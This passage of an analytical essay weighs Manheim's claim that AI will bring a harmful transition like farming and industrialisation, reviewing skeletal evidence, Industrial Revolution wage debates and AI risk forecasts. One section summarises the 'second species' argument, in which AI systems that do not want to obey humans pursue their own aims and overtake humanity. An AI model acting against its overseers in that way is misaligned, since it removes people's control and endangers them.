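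| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| ChatGPT's list | 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.996 |
| ChatGPT's list and the three medical advances | 5 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| All of these, with refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles | 5 of 11 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.72 |

The expected rate falls from 6/7 to less than a half, even though no one has learned anything new about the past. A washing machine admittedly isn't a revolution on the scale of farming, but someone has to decide how big a change must be to count, and here that decision affects the answer more than any historical evidence does.

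People who agree on the list will still classify its items differently. One reader of Manheim's essay accepted farming and writing as harmful, doubted iron, and thought electricity and telecommunications had mostly been good for the people they reached. Another argued that sanitation did harm in countries where it arrived before better farming, because the population outgrew its food supply. Manheim welcomed this as a sign that the problem was more universal than he had claimed. Counting sanitation as harmful would raise the rate for the eight cases from 0.6 to 0.7.

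### Why some technologies would hurt first

Manheim groups AI with farming rather than with vaccines because of whom each technology benefits. A vaccine is directly good for the person who gets it, whereas a technology that changes production or coordination, or gives some group more power, tends to favour people who are already powerful, often at the expense of everyone else. This supports his argument more than the count does, because it offers a mechanism that can be tested against AI. The mechanism plausibly applies to software that does office work, but the case is weaker for software that helps to design vaccines.

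The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) also reject the idea that higher productivity automatically benefits workers. They object that the long view of industrialisation leaves out workers' struggles for a fair share. According to MIT's summary of their paper, workers will need enough political and bargaining power to share in the gains from AI. Their argument supports Manheim's mechanism but makes the harm look less inevitable, since it depends on who has power when the technology arrives.

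Manheim seems to adjust the mechanism as he goes. ChatGPT suggested that the printing press was immediately beneficial, and he disagreed because religious wars and propaganda came before the benefits of mass literacy. He explains that bicycles caused little disruption because trains already existed. Each judgement may be right, but with enough of them he could fit the rule to any technology after the fact. A proper test would have one person sort technologies by how they work and another, who hasn't seen the sorting, judge whom the technologies harmed.

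Manheim is also imprecise about timing. He writes that the revolutions harmed the vast majority of those "immediately affected". Later he says that the immediate effects were more food from farming, and jobs and mass-produced goods from industry, and that the problems came with the second-order effects. In a footnote he imagines farming helping people for years or decades before harming them for millennia. His full account is therefore that technology helps people at first, then harms them, and then helps them again.

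He needs the early good phase to explain why AI's benefits so far, such as faster research with little effect on overall employment, don't count against his argument. He is right that they are weak evidence, because a technology can be useful for years before it changes who has power. But including this phase also makes his argument much harder to refute, because if AI is doing good, we may still be in the first phase, and nobody can say how long it will last.

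### The two-to-one forecast

Manheim's forecast is more modest than some of his prose. If transhumanists (people who favour using technology to transcend human limits) agree that the world got at least a moderately good future with artificial superintelligence in 2040, he expects widespread agreement that there was some period when it was clearly net negative. He offers odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of two-thirds, and says he is not very confident.

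The condition excludes futures in which AI kills everyone and futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, so Manheim's two-thirds is not an estimate of the risk of disaster. The forecast also sets no minimum length for "some period", so a few clearly bad weeks would make it come true, even though Manheim lists a bad phase lasting weeks instead of years among the ways he might be wrong.

The forecast would fail in another of his scenarios, where a well-behaved superintelligence arrives so fast that it provides everyone with an income before it eliminates their jobs. He thinks this sounds like science fiction. The forecast could also fail because it requires widespread agreement, and people are still arguing about whether early industrial workers were better or worse off.

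### How long the bad period would last

On Manheim's figures, the harmful period lasted 10,000 years for farming and closer to 100 for industry. He suggests that AI may continue the trend, in which case we might be in for one exceptionally terrible year. This assumes that the third period will be a hundredth as long as the second, just as the second was a hundredth as long as the first. (He writes "on a logistic scale", but presumably means a logarithmic one.)

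A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so these two are no evidence of a trend. On an ordinary scale, a line through 10,000 years and 100 years would put the length of the next bad period at minus 9,800 years. A logarithmic scale avoids this absurd result, but that is no reason to think history follows one. Testing the trend requires a third case, and Manheim gives no durations for writing, iron or electricity.

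The answer is also very sensitive to figures that nobody knows well. If farming's bad period lasted 2,000 years and industry's is still taken to be 100, the next one would last 100²/2,000, or 5 years. If farming's lasted 10,000 years and industry's 40, the next would last 40²/10,000, or 0.16 of a year, about two months. These inputs are only illustrative, but modest changes to them change the prediction by a factor of about thirty.

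A bigger problem is that the trend has no explanation. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, so if it made people miserable for 10,000 years, the misery ended only around the time that industry and modern medicine arrived. In that case, a later revolution ended the harm from farming, and the harm lasted until that revolution came. This doesn't imply that the harm from AI would end quickly or without outside help. Garfinkel also finds that the changes important technologies bring typically happen very gradually, because of various obstacles. A bad period of one year would require most of those obstacles to disappear.

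### From hardship to catastrophe

The length of the transition matters because of what might happen during it. Manheim imagines unemployment, riots, collapsing governments and a loss of trust in anything people haven't seen for themselves. He adds that even a brief transition could include large-scale biological weapons or nuclear war. He thinks most people would oppose a revolution that brought such catastrophes, whatever it promised afterwards.

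When the risk in any one year is small, the total risk is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years. One bad year is then as dangerous as a bad century only if it is about a hundred times as dangerous as an average year of that century. So unless the same dangers were concentrated in less time, a shorter transition would be safer. Manheim allows for this possibility when he says that we might get through quickly enough to be lucky and avoid engineered plagues and nuclear war.

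The history of farming and industry can't show how dangerous such a year would be, because no early farmer or mill owner could have made a pathogen that killed most of humanity, however miserable their societies were. That history can help us judge whether a revolution brings hardship. Whether hardship would lead someone to use a terrible weapon, and whether AI would make that weapon easier to get, depends on present-day biology and politics.

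Past wars might support the argument if industrialisation made them deadlier, and readers of the essay debated whether it had. One posted a table from the chatbot Claude in which combat deaths per year rose steeply from the Thirty Years' War to the world wars. Another pointed out that the table omitted the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed 20 to 30 million people between 1850 and 1864. Someone replied that the rebellion supported the theory anyway, because the armies used mass-produced weapons. Combat deaths also understate the toll of older wars, in which many people died of hunger. Karnofsky finds it unclear whether violence has declined over the past few centuries once he includes large atrocities. Someone also replied that industrial war would look far worse if there had been a third world war, which may be true, but a hypothetical war isn't historical evidence.

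### Totals, averages and better institutions

One reader accepted that farming made the average person worse off but asked about total well-being instead. The reader argued that by 1000 AD there were probably more well-off people than the entire population of 10,000 BC, and that the rest probably had lives worth living. The first claim is believable given the population figures. Karnofsky cites an estimate of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC. Han China alone later had sixty million subjects, so if one in fifteen was well off, they would have equaled the whole earlier population.

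The reply was that this is very little comfort to living people who expect their own lives to get worse. The reader's point is about whether farming was good for the world, which depends on whether it is good to create more people, while Manheim's premise is about what happened to the people farming affected. The argument from totals might not apply to AI anyway, because farming increased the total by producing enough food to support more people, and there is no obvious reason why AI would do the same.

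Another reader thought that a larger population had also been good for individuals, since it gave them more security, friends and potential partners. The reply was that taxes took the surplus, and that a farmer tied to one plot did not necessarily know more people than a forager who moved around. The reader conceded, having imagined people knowingly trading one way of life for another and not realised how long the transition took. The length of the transition is a difficulty for Manheim too, because if the change was so slow that nobody could see where it was leading, it is hard to say who the people "immediately affected" were, or what other life we should compare theirs with.

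The strongest objection to the forecast is that modern societies may handle a revolution better than earlier ones did. A reader compared AI with the resource curse, the tendency of oil or diamonds to leave the population of a badly governed country worse off. Norway found oil and prospered, and the reader suggested that today's democracies might do the same with AI, but was not confident that they would. The reply was that Norway escaped the curse because oil is a far smaller part of its economy, though institutions do make a difference, and regulation stopped the worst abuses of the Industrial Revolution.

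If that is right about Norway, the comparison favours Manheim, because a technology that transformed the whole economy would be more like oil in a country that has little else. But size and institutions are hard to separate, since a well-run country is more likely to have other industries. The concession about regulation also undermines using the length of past bad periods to predict the length of the next. If laws shortened the harm from industry, the length of a bad period depends partly on what governments do, and governments can now copy two centuries of factory and public health laws. But workers could press for such laws partly because employers needed their labour. An AI that replaced most human labour, which is Garfinkel's condition for comparing it with the two great revolutions, would weaken that form of pressure.

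### A revolution or a new species

Manheim also questions his own base rate because AI may belong with the arrival of a new, smarter species rather than with technological revolutions. Richard Ngo calls this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Human intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, which gives us more control over the world than any other species has. If AI systems become better than us at those tasks and don't want to obey us, humanity might become the second most powerful species on Earth.

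AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a page on a research group's wiki, lists several objections to the argument. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't obviously dominate them. A calculator is better at sums than any human but has no power over anyone. Human dominance may also come less from individual brains than from culture, which lets people store knowledge and pass it on. The elephant example is a weak objection, since elephants and moths hardly compete for anything. The point about culture is stronger, but it is less reassuring if machines can also store and share knowledge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the second species argument the most succinct argument for AI risk, but also "very far from airtight logic".

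The arrival of new species is at least as thin a reference class as technological revolutions. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, but these cases are not fully independent, because the newcomer was the same species every time. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* discusses a better outcome, mutualism, in which each species provides something of value to the other. Counting such relationships would lower the rate of disaster, much as counting vaccines lowered the rate of harm from technology. They are relevant to AI only if people would have something to offer a more capable system.

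Forecasters who start from different views of history can reach very different estimates of the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with outstanding records of prediction. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that powerful AI would exist by then. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

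The experiment doesn't prove that the choice of starting point caused the more than 150-fold gap. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed, and the groups also differed in how far they trusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Much of their disagreement was about how fast things would go wrong. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 40 per cent for the worried and 30 per cent for the sceptics.

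The two reference classes also differ in the outcomes they can contain. Humanity survived every revolution on Manheim's lists, but the selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described guarantees that. The extinct mammals do appear in the record, because another species survived to record them. Treating AI as one more technological revolution therefore excludes human extinction from the start. But treating it as a new species may assume the most disputed claim, that AI systems will have aims of their own and pursue them against ours.

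## How the shift to farming affected the people who lived through it

Manheim's premise that farming brought some ten thousand years of worse health draws on evidence that became widely known in the 1980s. The best-known statement of this view is Diamond's (1987) magazine article *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*, which calls the adoption of agriculture "in many ways a catastrophe from which we have never recovered".

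Diamond argued against the view that people took up farming because it gave them more food for less work. He noted that one group of Bushmen in the Kalahari spent 12 to 19 hours a week obtaining food, and the Hadza of Tanzania 14 hours or less. These figures leave out cooking and toolmaking. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, a review of living farmers and foragers, also warns that activity varies a great deal among people who get their food in the same way. Its evidence still leans towards Diamond's view, since farmers can be more active than foragers, their children usually start work younger, and among the Agta of the Philippines more time spent farming is associated with less time spent sitting around.

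But Diamond accepted that modern foragers, who have lived next to farmers for thousands of years, can't show us what life was like before farming, so he used skeletons as evidence instead.

### What the skeletons showed

In 1982, researchers met in Plattsburgh, New York, to test theories about how farming had affected health. The anthropologists Mark Nathan Cohen and George Armelagos published the papers two years later as *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*. According to a later review quoted in Discover, health declined in 19 of the 21 societies the book covered. Cohen later wrote a popular account, *Health and the Rise of Civilization*. A reviewer in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended reading it with some skepticism, but thought it showed convincingly that the shift to farming had not improved general health anywhere and had worsened it in most places.

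The researchers looked for a few kinds of damage in bones and teeth. Hungry or sick children grow less, so short adults suggest hard childhoods. Hunger or illness can also interrupt the growth of a child's teeth and leave permanent grooves in the enamel. Porous patches on the skull and in the eye sockets form when bone marrow expands. Researchers have often taken them as a sign of anaemia, although infections and other deficiencies can also cause them. Tooth decay often increased when people began to live on starchy crops.

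At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, archaeologists excavated about 800 skeletons from before and after people there took up intensive maize farming, around AD 1150. Compared with the foragers, the farmers had nearly 50 per cent more enamel defects, four times as much porous bone, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Their spines were more worn, probably from hard labour. Armelagos put life expectancy at birth at about 26 years before the change and 19 after it.

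Diamond's other main example was height. In Greece and Turkey, he reported, men's average height fell from 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC, and women's fell from 5 feet 5 inches to 5 feet. He blamed a diet of one or a few starchy crops, the risk of starvation when a crop failed, and crowded settlements where diseases spread. He also blamed farming for inequality, citing royal skeletons from Mycenae in Greece, from about 1500 BC, that were two or three inches taller than those of commoners and had better teeth.

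Later popular accounts stretched the decline over the whole of farming's history. Discover's *Early Farmers Were Sicker and Shorter Than Their Forager Ancestors* describes an effect that began about 10,000 years ago and lasted for thousands of years, with height and health improving especially in the last 75. Diamond's own examples don't support a decline that long. Intensive maize farming at Dickson Mounds began less than 900 years ago, and he says that heights in Greece and Turkey were already rising slowly by classical times. Enamel defects along the Nile had a similar history. According to a survey of earlier work in *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*, their frequency rose from about 40 per cent to 70 per cent when farming arrived, but was back to about 40 per cent at Kerma in Nubia by 1720 to 1550 BC. (Kerma is a long way from the earlier Egyptian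 cemeteries, so some of that difference may be between places and not between dates.)

### The osteological paradox

In 1992 the anthropologist James Wood and three colleagues published "The Osteological Paradox", which questioned whether researchers could infer a population's health directly from its skeletons. They argued that a cemetery with more damaged bones might belong to the healthier population.

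Bone lesions take time to form. A child who dies within a week of catching an infection has none, while a child who survives the same infection for months may carry lesions into adulthood. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 forager children and 100 farm children catch the same serious disease. Eighty of the foragers die quickly and 20 live long enough to develop lesions. The farm children have more to eat, so only 40 die quickly and 60 develop lesions. An archaeologist who digs up all 200 will find lesions on 20 per cent of the foragers and 60 per cent of the farmers, and may conclude that farming tripled the amount of disease, when in fact both groups had the same number of infections and farming halved the number of quick deaths.

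Skeletons in a cemetery are also a biased sample of the population. Children who died at ten were probably frailer than the ten-year-olds who survived, so their bones are a poor guide to the health of the average child. The size of this bias depends on how much people differed in frailty, which can't be measured directly from skeletons.

Wood and his colleagues' third point is that the average age at death equals life expectancy at birth in a population of constant size, but is lower in a growing one. Each generation in a growing population is larger than the one before, so children account for a larger share of deaths.

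To see how much this can matter, imagine that half of all people die at 2 and half at 50, so that life expectancy is 26. If the population grows at a rate *r* a year, the people now dying at 50 come from a generation of births smaller by a factor of e^(−48*r*) than the one that supplies the deaths at 2. The average age at death is then

(2 + 50e^(−48*r*)) / (1 + e^(−48*r*)).

With no growth this gives 26. With growth of 1.25 per cent a year it gives 19, which matches the whole fall at Dickson Mounds, even though nobody's chance of surviving has changed. That is very fast growth for a prehistoric village. The population would double about every 55 years, and the growth would have to continue for generations. Growth probably can't explain the whole fall, but it could easily explain some of it.

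Cohen defended the original reading with evidence from outside the cemeteries, such as estimates that growing cereals returned less food per hour of work than hunting large animals. Armelagos and Alan Goodman found that people at Dickson Mounds with enamel defects tended to die younger than people without them, which counts against the idea that the defects are simply signs of tough survivors. It doesn't fully answer Wood, though, because a sickly child who lived to 25 with grooved teeth might have died at 3 in a forager camp.

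The paradox means that a count of lesions can't show how healthy early farmers were without some independent evidence about who died and when. It is not evidence that they were healthy. Reitsema and McIlvaine (2014) note that even with such evidence, "health" is hard to define. The World Health Organization's definition includes mental and social well-being, which is hard to measure even in living people.

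### Height, genes and milk

Researchers usually compare the heights of adults, so the number of children in a cemetery matters less. But average adult height can still fall if more stunted children survive to adulthood. Height also depends heavily on genes, and the people who brought farming to Europe were largely migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European foragers were genetically tall and that the height predicted from people's genes fell sharply when farming arrived. Some of the decline in height may therefore be due to ancestry rather than hunger or disease.

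*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the effects of genes and living conditions on height. It compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their long bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Allowing for those genetic differences, Neolithic people (those from the first farming periods) were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers and 2.2 centimetres shorter than later Europeans.

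Both gaps shrank when the researchers also allowed for broader differences in ancestry. The gap with the foragers fell to 2.8 centimetres, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in eight if there were no real difference. The gap with later people fell to 0.4 centimetres. The sample included only 23 foragers, and the genetic score accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in height, so the correction probably missed much of the genetic effect. The study is modest evidence that the conditions people grew up in worsened when farming arrived, though by much less than Diamond's figure of six inches for Greek and Turkish men would suggest. Its evidence for a later recovery is very weak.

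Other studies find a recovery. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and concluded that growth was impaired at first and then recovered gradually over 6,000 years. But taller people from the steppe moved into Europe during that time, so genes could explain part of both the decline and the improvement.

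In the central Mediterranean, the decline in people's height is hard to blame on farming alone, because it began long before farming arrived about 8,100 years ago. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) tracks body size in and around Italy over 30,000 years. Average height began to fall faster about 9,000 years ago, reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago and then gradually recovered, with women lagging behind men. The exact date of the faster fall is somewhat uncertain because it comes from a smooth curve fitted to scattered skeletons, and smoothing can make a sudden drop appear to start too early. But smoothing can't easily explain a decline that had been under way for thousands of years.

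Parkinson and colleagues also used 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites to estimate how the population changed, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. The population rose quickly when farming arrived, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for a thousand years. Diamond had guessed that early farmers enjoyed a brief abundance until the population outgrew its food supply. The boom fits his guess, but people kept getting shorter while the population shrank, when each person should have had more food. Parkinson and colleagues discuss another possibility, that early farmers' bodies put more energy into fighting infection and having children and less into growing, which may have made them shorter but helped them survive and reproduce.

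The largest of these comparisons is *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), which covered 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites over 25,000 years, according to Western University (2023), where Stock works. Between 7,000 and 2,000 years ago, people grew taller and heavier in regions where adults were evolving the ability to digest milk, against the trend elsewhere. In a later article, *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, members of the team add that in many regions bodies had begun to shrink before farming began there.

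Studies still usually find a decline. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling stature in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Americas. It also lists places where height stayed the same or rose, including some where people took up wet-rice farming, which yields more food. But if people were already getting shorter before they farmed, farming can't have caused all of the decline. Cohen thought that most foragers farmed only when they had to, because their numbers had outgrown the wild food supply. If he was right, some of those who took up farming were already short of food, and a fair comparison is between how they fared as farmers and how they would have fared without farming.

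### Was there one agricultural revolution?

People in different regions began to farm thousands of years apart, and in some places the transition was very slow. In what is now Pakistan, people were growing crops at Mehrgarh about 8,500 years ago, but according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, farming became the main source of food in northern India only about 4,000 years ago, and later still in the south. In between, people combined crops with hunting, herding and gathering. Stock and colleagues distinguish slow transitions, where people domesticated plants and animals themselves, from abrupt ones, where migrants brought farming with them. In Italy the transition took only a few centuries, so some foragers there may have seen their world change, though part of the change they saw was the arrival of migrants.

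In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott emphasizes that the shift was slow, with the first states in Mesopotamia appearing about four thousand years after people there had domesticated crops and settled in villages. He argues that states grew up around grain because it ripens above ground at a predictable time, and a tax collector can see it, measure it and carry it away. In his account, much of the misery commonly blamed on farming came from crowding and from rulers who forced people to grow more than they needed.

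Specialists have objected that Scott generalizes too much from southern Mesopotamia, and that the evidence for mass forced labour in the earliest states is thin. Scott acknowledges that scholars disagree about how much slavery there was. His chronology doesn't depend on that dispute, and it counts against the part of Manheim's premise that says the powerful took most of the gains. People farmed in Mesopotamia for thousands of years before there were kings to tax them, and the tall royals in Diamond's example lived some five thousand years after farming reached Greece.

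*The Dawn of Everything* (2021), by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, goes further and denies that there was an agricultural revolution. Experiments with wild wheat suggest that people could have domesticated it within a couple of centuries, but in the Fertile Crescent domestication took about three thousand years. Graeber and Wengrow infer that people were in no hurry to commit to farming, and that many grew a few crops on flooded land while living mostly on other things. In Britain, many communities seem to have given up growing cereals about 3300 BC and gone back to gathering hazelnuts, although they kept their cattle. Graeber and Wengrow also describe foragers on the north-west coast of North America who had nobles and kept slaves, which contradicts Diamond's claim that only farming could support a ruling class.

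The ancient historian Walter Scheidel, among others, replied that a slow change can still be decisive. Large states nearly everywhere eventually depended on farming, however many villages experimented with it or abandoned it, and he thinks Graeber and Wengrow give too much weight to people's political choices and too little to material conditions. Archaeologists also dispute how far the British retreat from cereals went, since people in parts of Scotland kept growing them. Scheidel's objection seems right about the long run. But for an argument about the people who lived through the transition, Graeber and Wengrow's evidence that it was slow and sometimes reversed matters more, because people who could drop farming when it disappointed them were not yet trapped by it.

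### Were foragers more violent?

Farming might have made people sicker but safer from violence. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker compiled estimates of violent death from prehistoric graves and from anthropologists' studies of people without states. Violence accounted for an average of about 15 per cent of deaths at his prehistoric sites. He put the figure for the whole world in the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, including deaths from wars, genocides and man-made famines.

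The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list of 21 sites was mostly a list of unusually bloody ones, and that archaeologists have found hardly any signs of war in some regions over very long periods. Researchers studying violence are more likely to choose a massacre site than a cemetery with few signs of it, so this is a serious worry about using the average as a base rate. Skeletons can also understate violence, because an arrow that misses the bone usually leaves no trace on them. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings recorded among 21 societies of mobile foragers and found that most involved a single killer. They concluded that most of the killings came from personal quarrels and the like, not war. That is relevant to whether war is ancient, but these killings still count toward the rate of violent death.

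Single finds also show that both foragers and early farmers could die violently, but not how often they did. At Nataruk in Kenya, foragers died in a massacre about 10,000 years ago. At Talheim in Germany, about 7,000 years ago, attackers killed 34 early farmers, including women and children, and threw them into a pit.

Even if Pinker's averages are right, they don't show that farming made people safer, because he compares societies with and without states, and those without states include farmers. The highest death rate among his prehistoric sites comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where the victims were villagers who grew maize. His average for living peoples who mix hunting with gardening is higher than his average for hunter-gatherers. If states brought peace, in many regions it came thousands of years after farming. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History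 of the Human Race?*, a post on Diamond's essay, confidently concludes that inequality increased with farming but leaves open whether violence and domination together got better or worse, and the present evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

### Which version of the premise survives

It seems likely that average health fell in many places where people took up farming, even on the least favourable account that specialists defend. On that account, bodies in many regions were already shrinking before farming, migrants' genes explain some of the remaining decline in size, and some of the extra lesions belong to people who would otherwise have died as children. But the decline in health appears on several continents and in several kinds of evidence, and no single objection explains all of it. Apart from the skeletal evidence, it is also plausible that living on a few crops in crowded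 villages made people ill. A decline in many places is a weaker claim than Manheim's, and nobody has shown that it holds for most of the people whom farming first affected, since skeletons come from a small and uneven selection of places.

The evidence does not support a uniform decline lasting ten thousand years. In the central Mediterranean, heights were recovering within about two thousand years of farming's arrival, and in the milk-drinking regions people grew larger during the supposed decline. Elsewhere, farming had hardly begun. People may still have been worse off than foragers for much of that time, because heights can partly recover while disease remains widespread, but that separate claim would need evidence from each region and period. Manheim's suggestion that AI's bad period might last only a year is therefore not based on an established length for the decline after farming.

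### More people, each worse off

Farming also led to much larger populations. Parkinson and colleagues cite genetic studies estimating that population growth increased fivefold after farming was adopted in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. One reason, according to Diamond, is that a forager mother had to carry her toddler from camp to camp, so she spaced her children about four years apart, while a farmer could have one every two years. Cohen described the result as trading quality for quantity. A blog post, *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people who wouldn’t exist*, rightly criticizes Diamond for never defining the "mistake" in his title. If farming was a mistake because it made the average life worse, then adding people whose lives are good but below average also counts as a mistake.

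Population growth also makes it harder to say that farming harmed people. Most people born a few centuries after their region took up farming would never have existed otherwise, because different parents would have met and had different children. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A sickly farmer whose life was worth living was worse off than an earlier forager, but farming did not make him worse off, since he would not have existed without it. One can still say that a world of healthier people would have been better, but that is a judgement about which population is preferable, and it needs an argument beyond the evidence from skeletons.

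Some people were harmed in the ordinary sense, including foragers who were already alive when farming reached them. Diamond supposes that farming bands outbred their neighbours and then killed them or drove them off, because a hundred malnourished farmers can still beat one healthy hunter. He offers little evidence for this, and in some places foragers and farmers mixed. Where it did happen, the foragers who lost their land would not have appeared in any comparison of farmers' teeth.

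## How the Industrial Revolution affected the people who lived through it

Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in 1845, and people have argued ever since about how typical it was. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, the modern dispute, which historians call the standard-of-living debate, began with a 1949 paper by T. S. Ashton. The debate bears on Manheim's premise that industry harmed most of the people directly involved in it, but to assess that premise we first need to know how many people were directly involved.

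### How many people worked in factories?

Manheim writes in *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* that over a third of the British population worked in a factory in 1840. He gives no source, and the true share was almost certainly under a tenth.

The 1841 census found about 18.5 million people in Great Britain, including children and others without paid work. The economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated the workforce at about 8.4 million, with about 40 per cent of it in manufacturing, mining and building. Manheim's figure looks like a version of that 40 per cent, with "workforce" changed to "population" and "industry" to "factory".

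Most industrial workers, such as tailors, bricklayers, blacksmiths and miners, did not work in factories. Even in 1851, Britain had more shoemakers than coal miners. Government returns for 1839 list about 420,000 people in textile mills, which were by far the biggest factory employers. More than half were female and nearly half were under 18. The returns omit ironworks, potteries and other large workplaces, so the table also shows the results if the true number of factory workers were three times as high.

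| Group, about 1840 | People | Share of workforce | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile factory workers | 0.42 million | 5% | 2% |
| All factory workers, if three times as many | 1.3 million | 15% | 7% |
| Everyone in manufacturing, mining and building | 3.4 million | 40% | 18% |
| Manheim's claim | over 6 million | over 70% | over 33% |

Correcting the figure doesn't change what happened to factory workers. If Manheim means only them by "directly involved", his premise may still be true, but it is about a small minority and can't support a forecast that AI will hurt most people. If he means everyone industry affected, most of those people worked outside factories, so dangerous factory work can't be the main harm, and his case depends on their pay and health.

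Cotton handloom weavers did worse than the mill workers. Britain had more than 200,000 of them in the 1820s, and their earnings collapsed between the Napoleonic Wars and the 1830s. Power looms were only part of the cause. The trade was also easy to learn, and too many people had taken it up.

### Did wages rise?

The main measure in the debate is the real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living. In 1983 the economists Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Feinstein made new estimates of earnings and prices in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) and found much smaller gains. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

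Gregory Clark is the leading recent optimist. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used eight centuries of builders' pay and found no trend in real wages before 1800. He argues that manual workers' incomes grew much faster than output per person during the Industrial Revolution, so workers gained more than their employers did.

Robert Allen thinks Engels was closer to the truth. In *Engels' pause* (2009), he combines Feinstein's wage estimates with standard estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period of near-stagnant wages after Engels, who published his book just as that period was ending.

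| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year | Real wage, total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 17% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 29% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | 89% |

The annual rates are Allen's, and compounding them gives the last column. Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been 45 before the average wage began to rise. But the choice of dates changes the conclusion, since the same data show no improvement from 1800 to 1830 and a rise of about half from 1760 to 1860.

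None of these series shows the average wage falling over the whole period. That is a problem for Manheim, because a worker whose pay stays the same while his employer gets rich has a grievance but is no worse off than before. Showing that industry harmed most workers requires evidence of harms that wages don't measure. Econlib suggests that unemployment, pollution, overcrowding and child labour could have turned a modest rise in income into a fall in living standards.

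### Why wages might have stalled

Allen explains the pause with a model of the economy. The new technology needed a lot of capital, including housing for the growing towns as well as machines, and employers could hardly substitute labour for it. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810, whereas many economic models assume a value of 1. Capital was therefore scarce, and its rate of return rose from nearly 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth.

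Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new investment came from profits and rents. Allen estimates that

*I*/*Y* = 0.196*φ*<sub>K</sub> + 0.138*φ*<sub>T</sub>,

where *I* is investment, *Y* is national income, and *φ*<sub>K</sub> and *φ*<sub>T</sub> are the shares of income that went to capitalists and landowners. By this equation, moving 10 per cent of national income from wages to profits would raise investment by about 2 per cent of national income. Investment eventually caught up with the demand for capital, and wages started to rise with productivity. So in the model, the squeeze on workers paid for the growth that ended it.

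Allen set up the model using income shares for 1770 and 1860 only, and it reproduces the timing of the changes in between, which is a point in its favour. He also thinks he doesn't need the rival explanation that bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain kept food expensive. But he chose the model's rate of technical progress to match actual output, which already reflects any effects of the wars and harvests, so the model's good fit doesn't show that they were unimportant.

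Nicholas Crafts, whose output estimates Allen uses, later questioned whether employers gained much at workers' expense. In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), he points out that workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, mostly food, while labour's share of income depends on the prices of everything the economy produces. If food prices rise faster than other prices, real wages can lag behind output even though workers receive the same share of income. Crafts finds that labour's share changed little, and he blames slow wage growth mainly on slow productivity growth.

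Allen anticipated part of this objection. He says labour's share still fell when measured in the prices of the time, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that is only about half the fall that his real wage and output figures imply for the same years, so Crafts's point about prices seems to have some merit. If Crafts is right, the Industrial Revolution is a poor precedent for a technology that makes its owners rich by taking income from workers, though it may still be a good precedent for one that takes decades to raise anyone's pay.

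### Why the estimates differ

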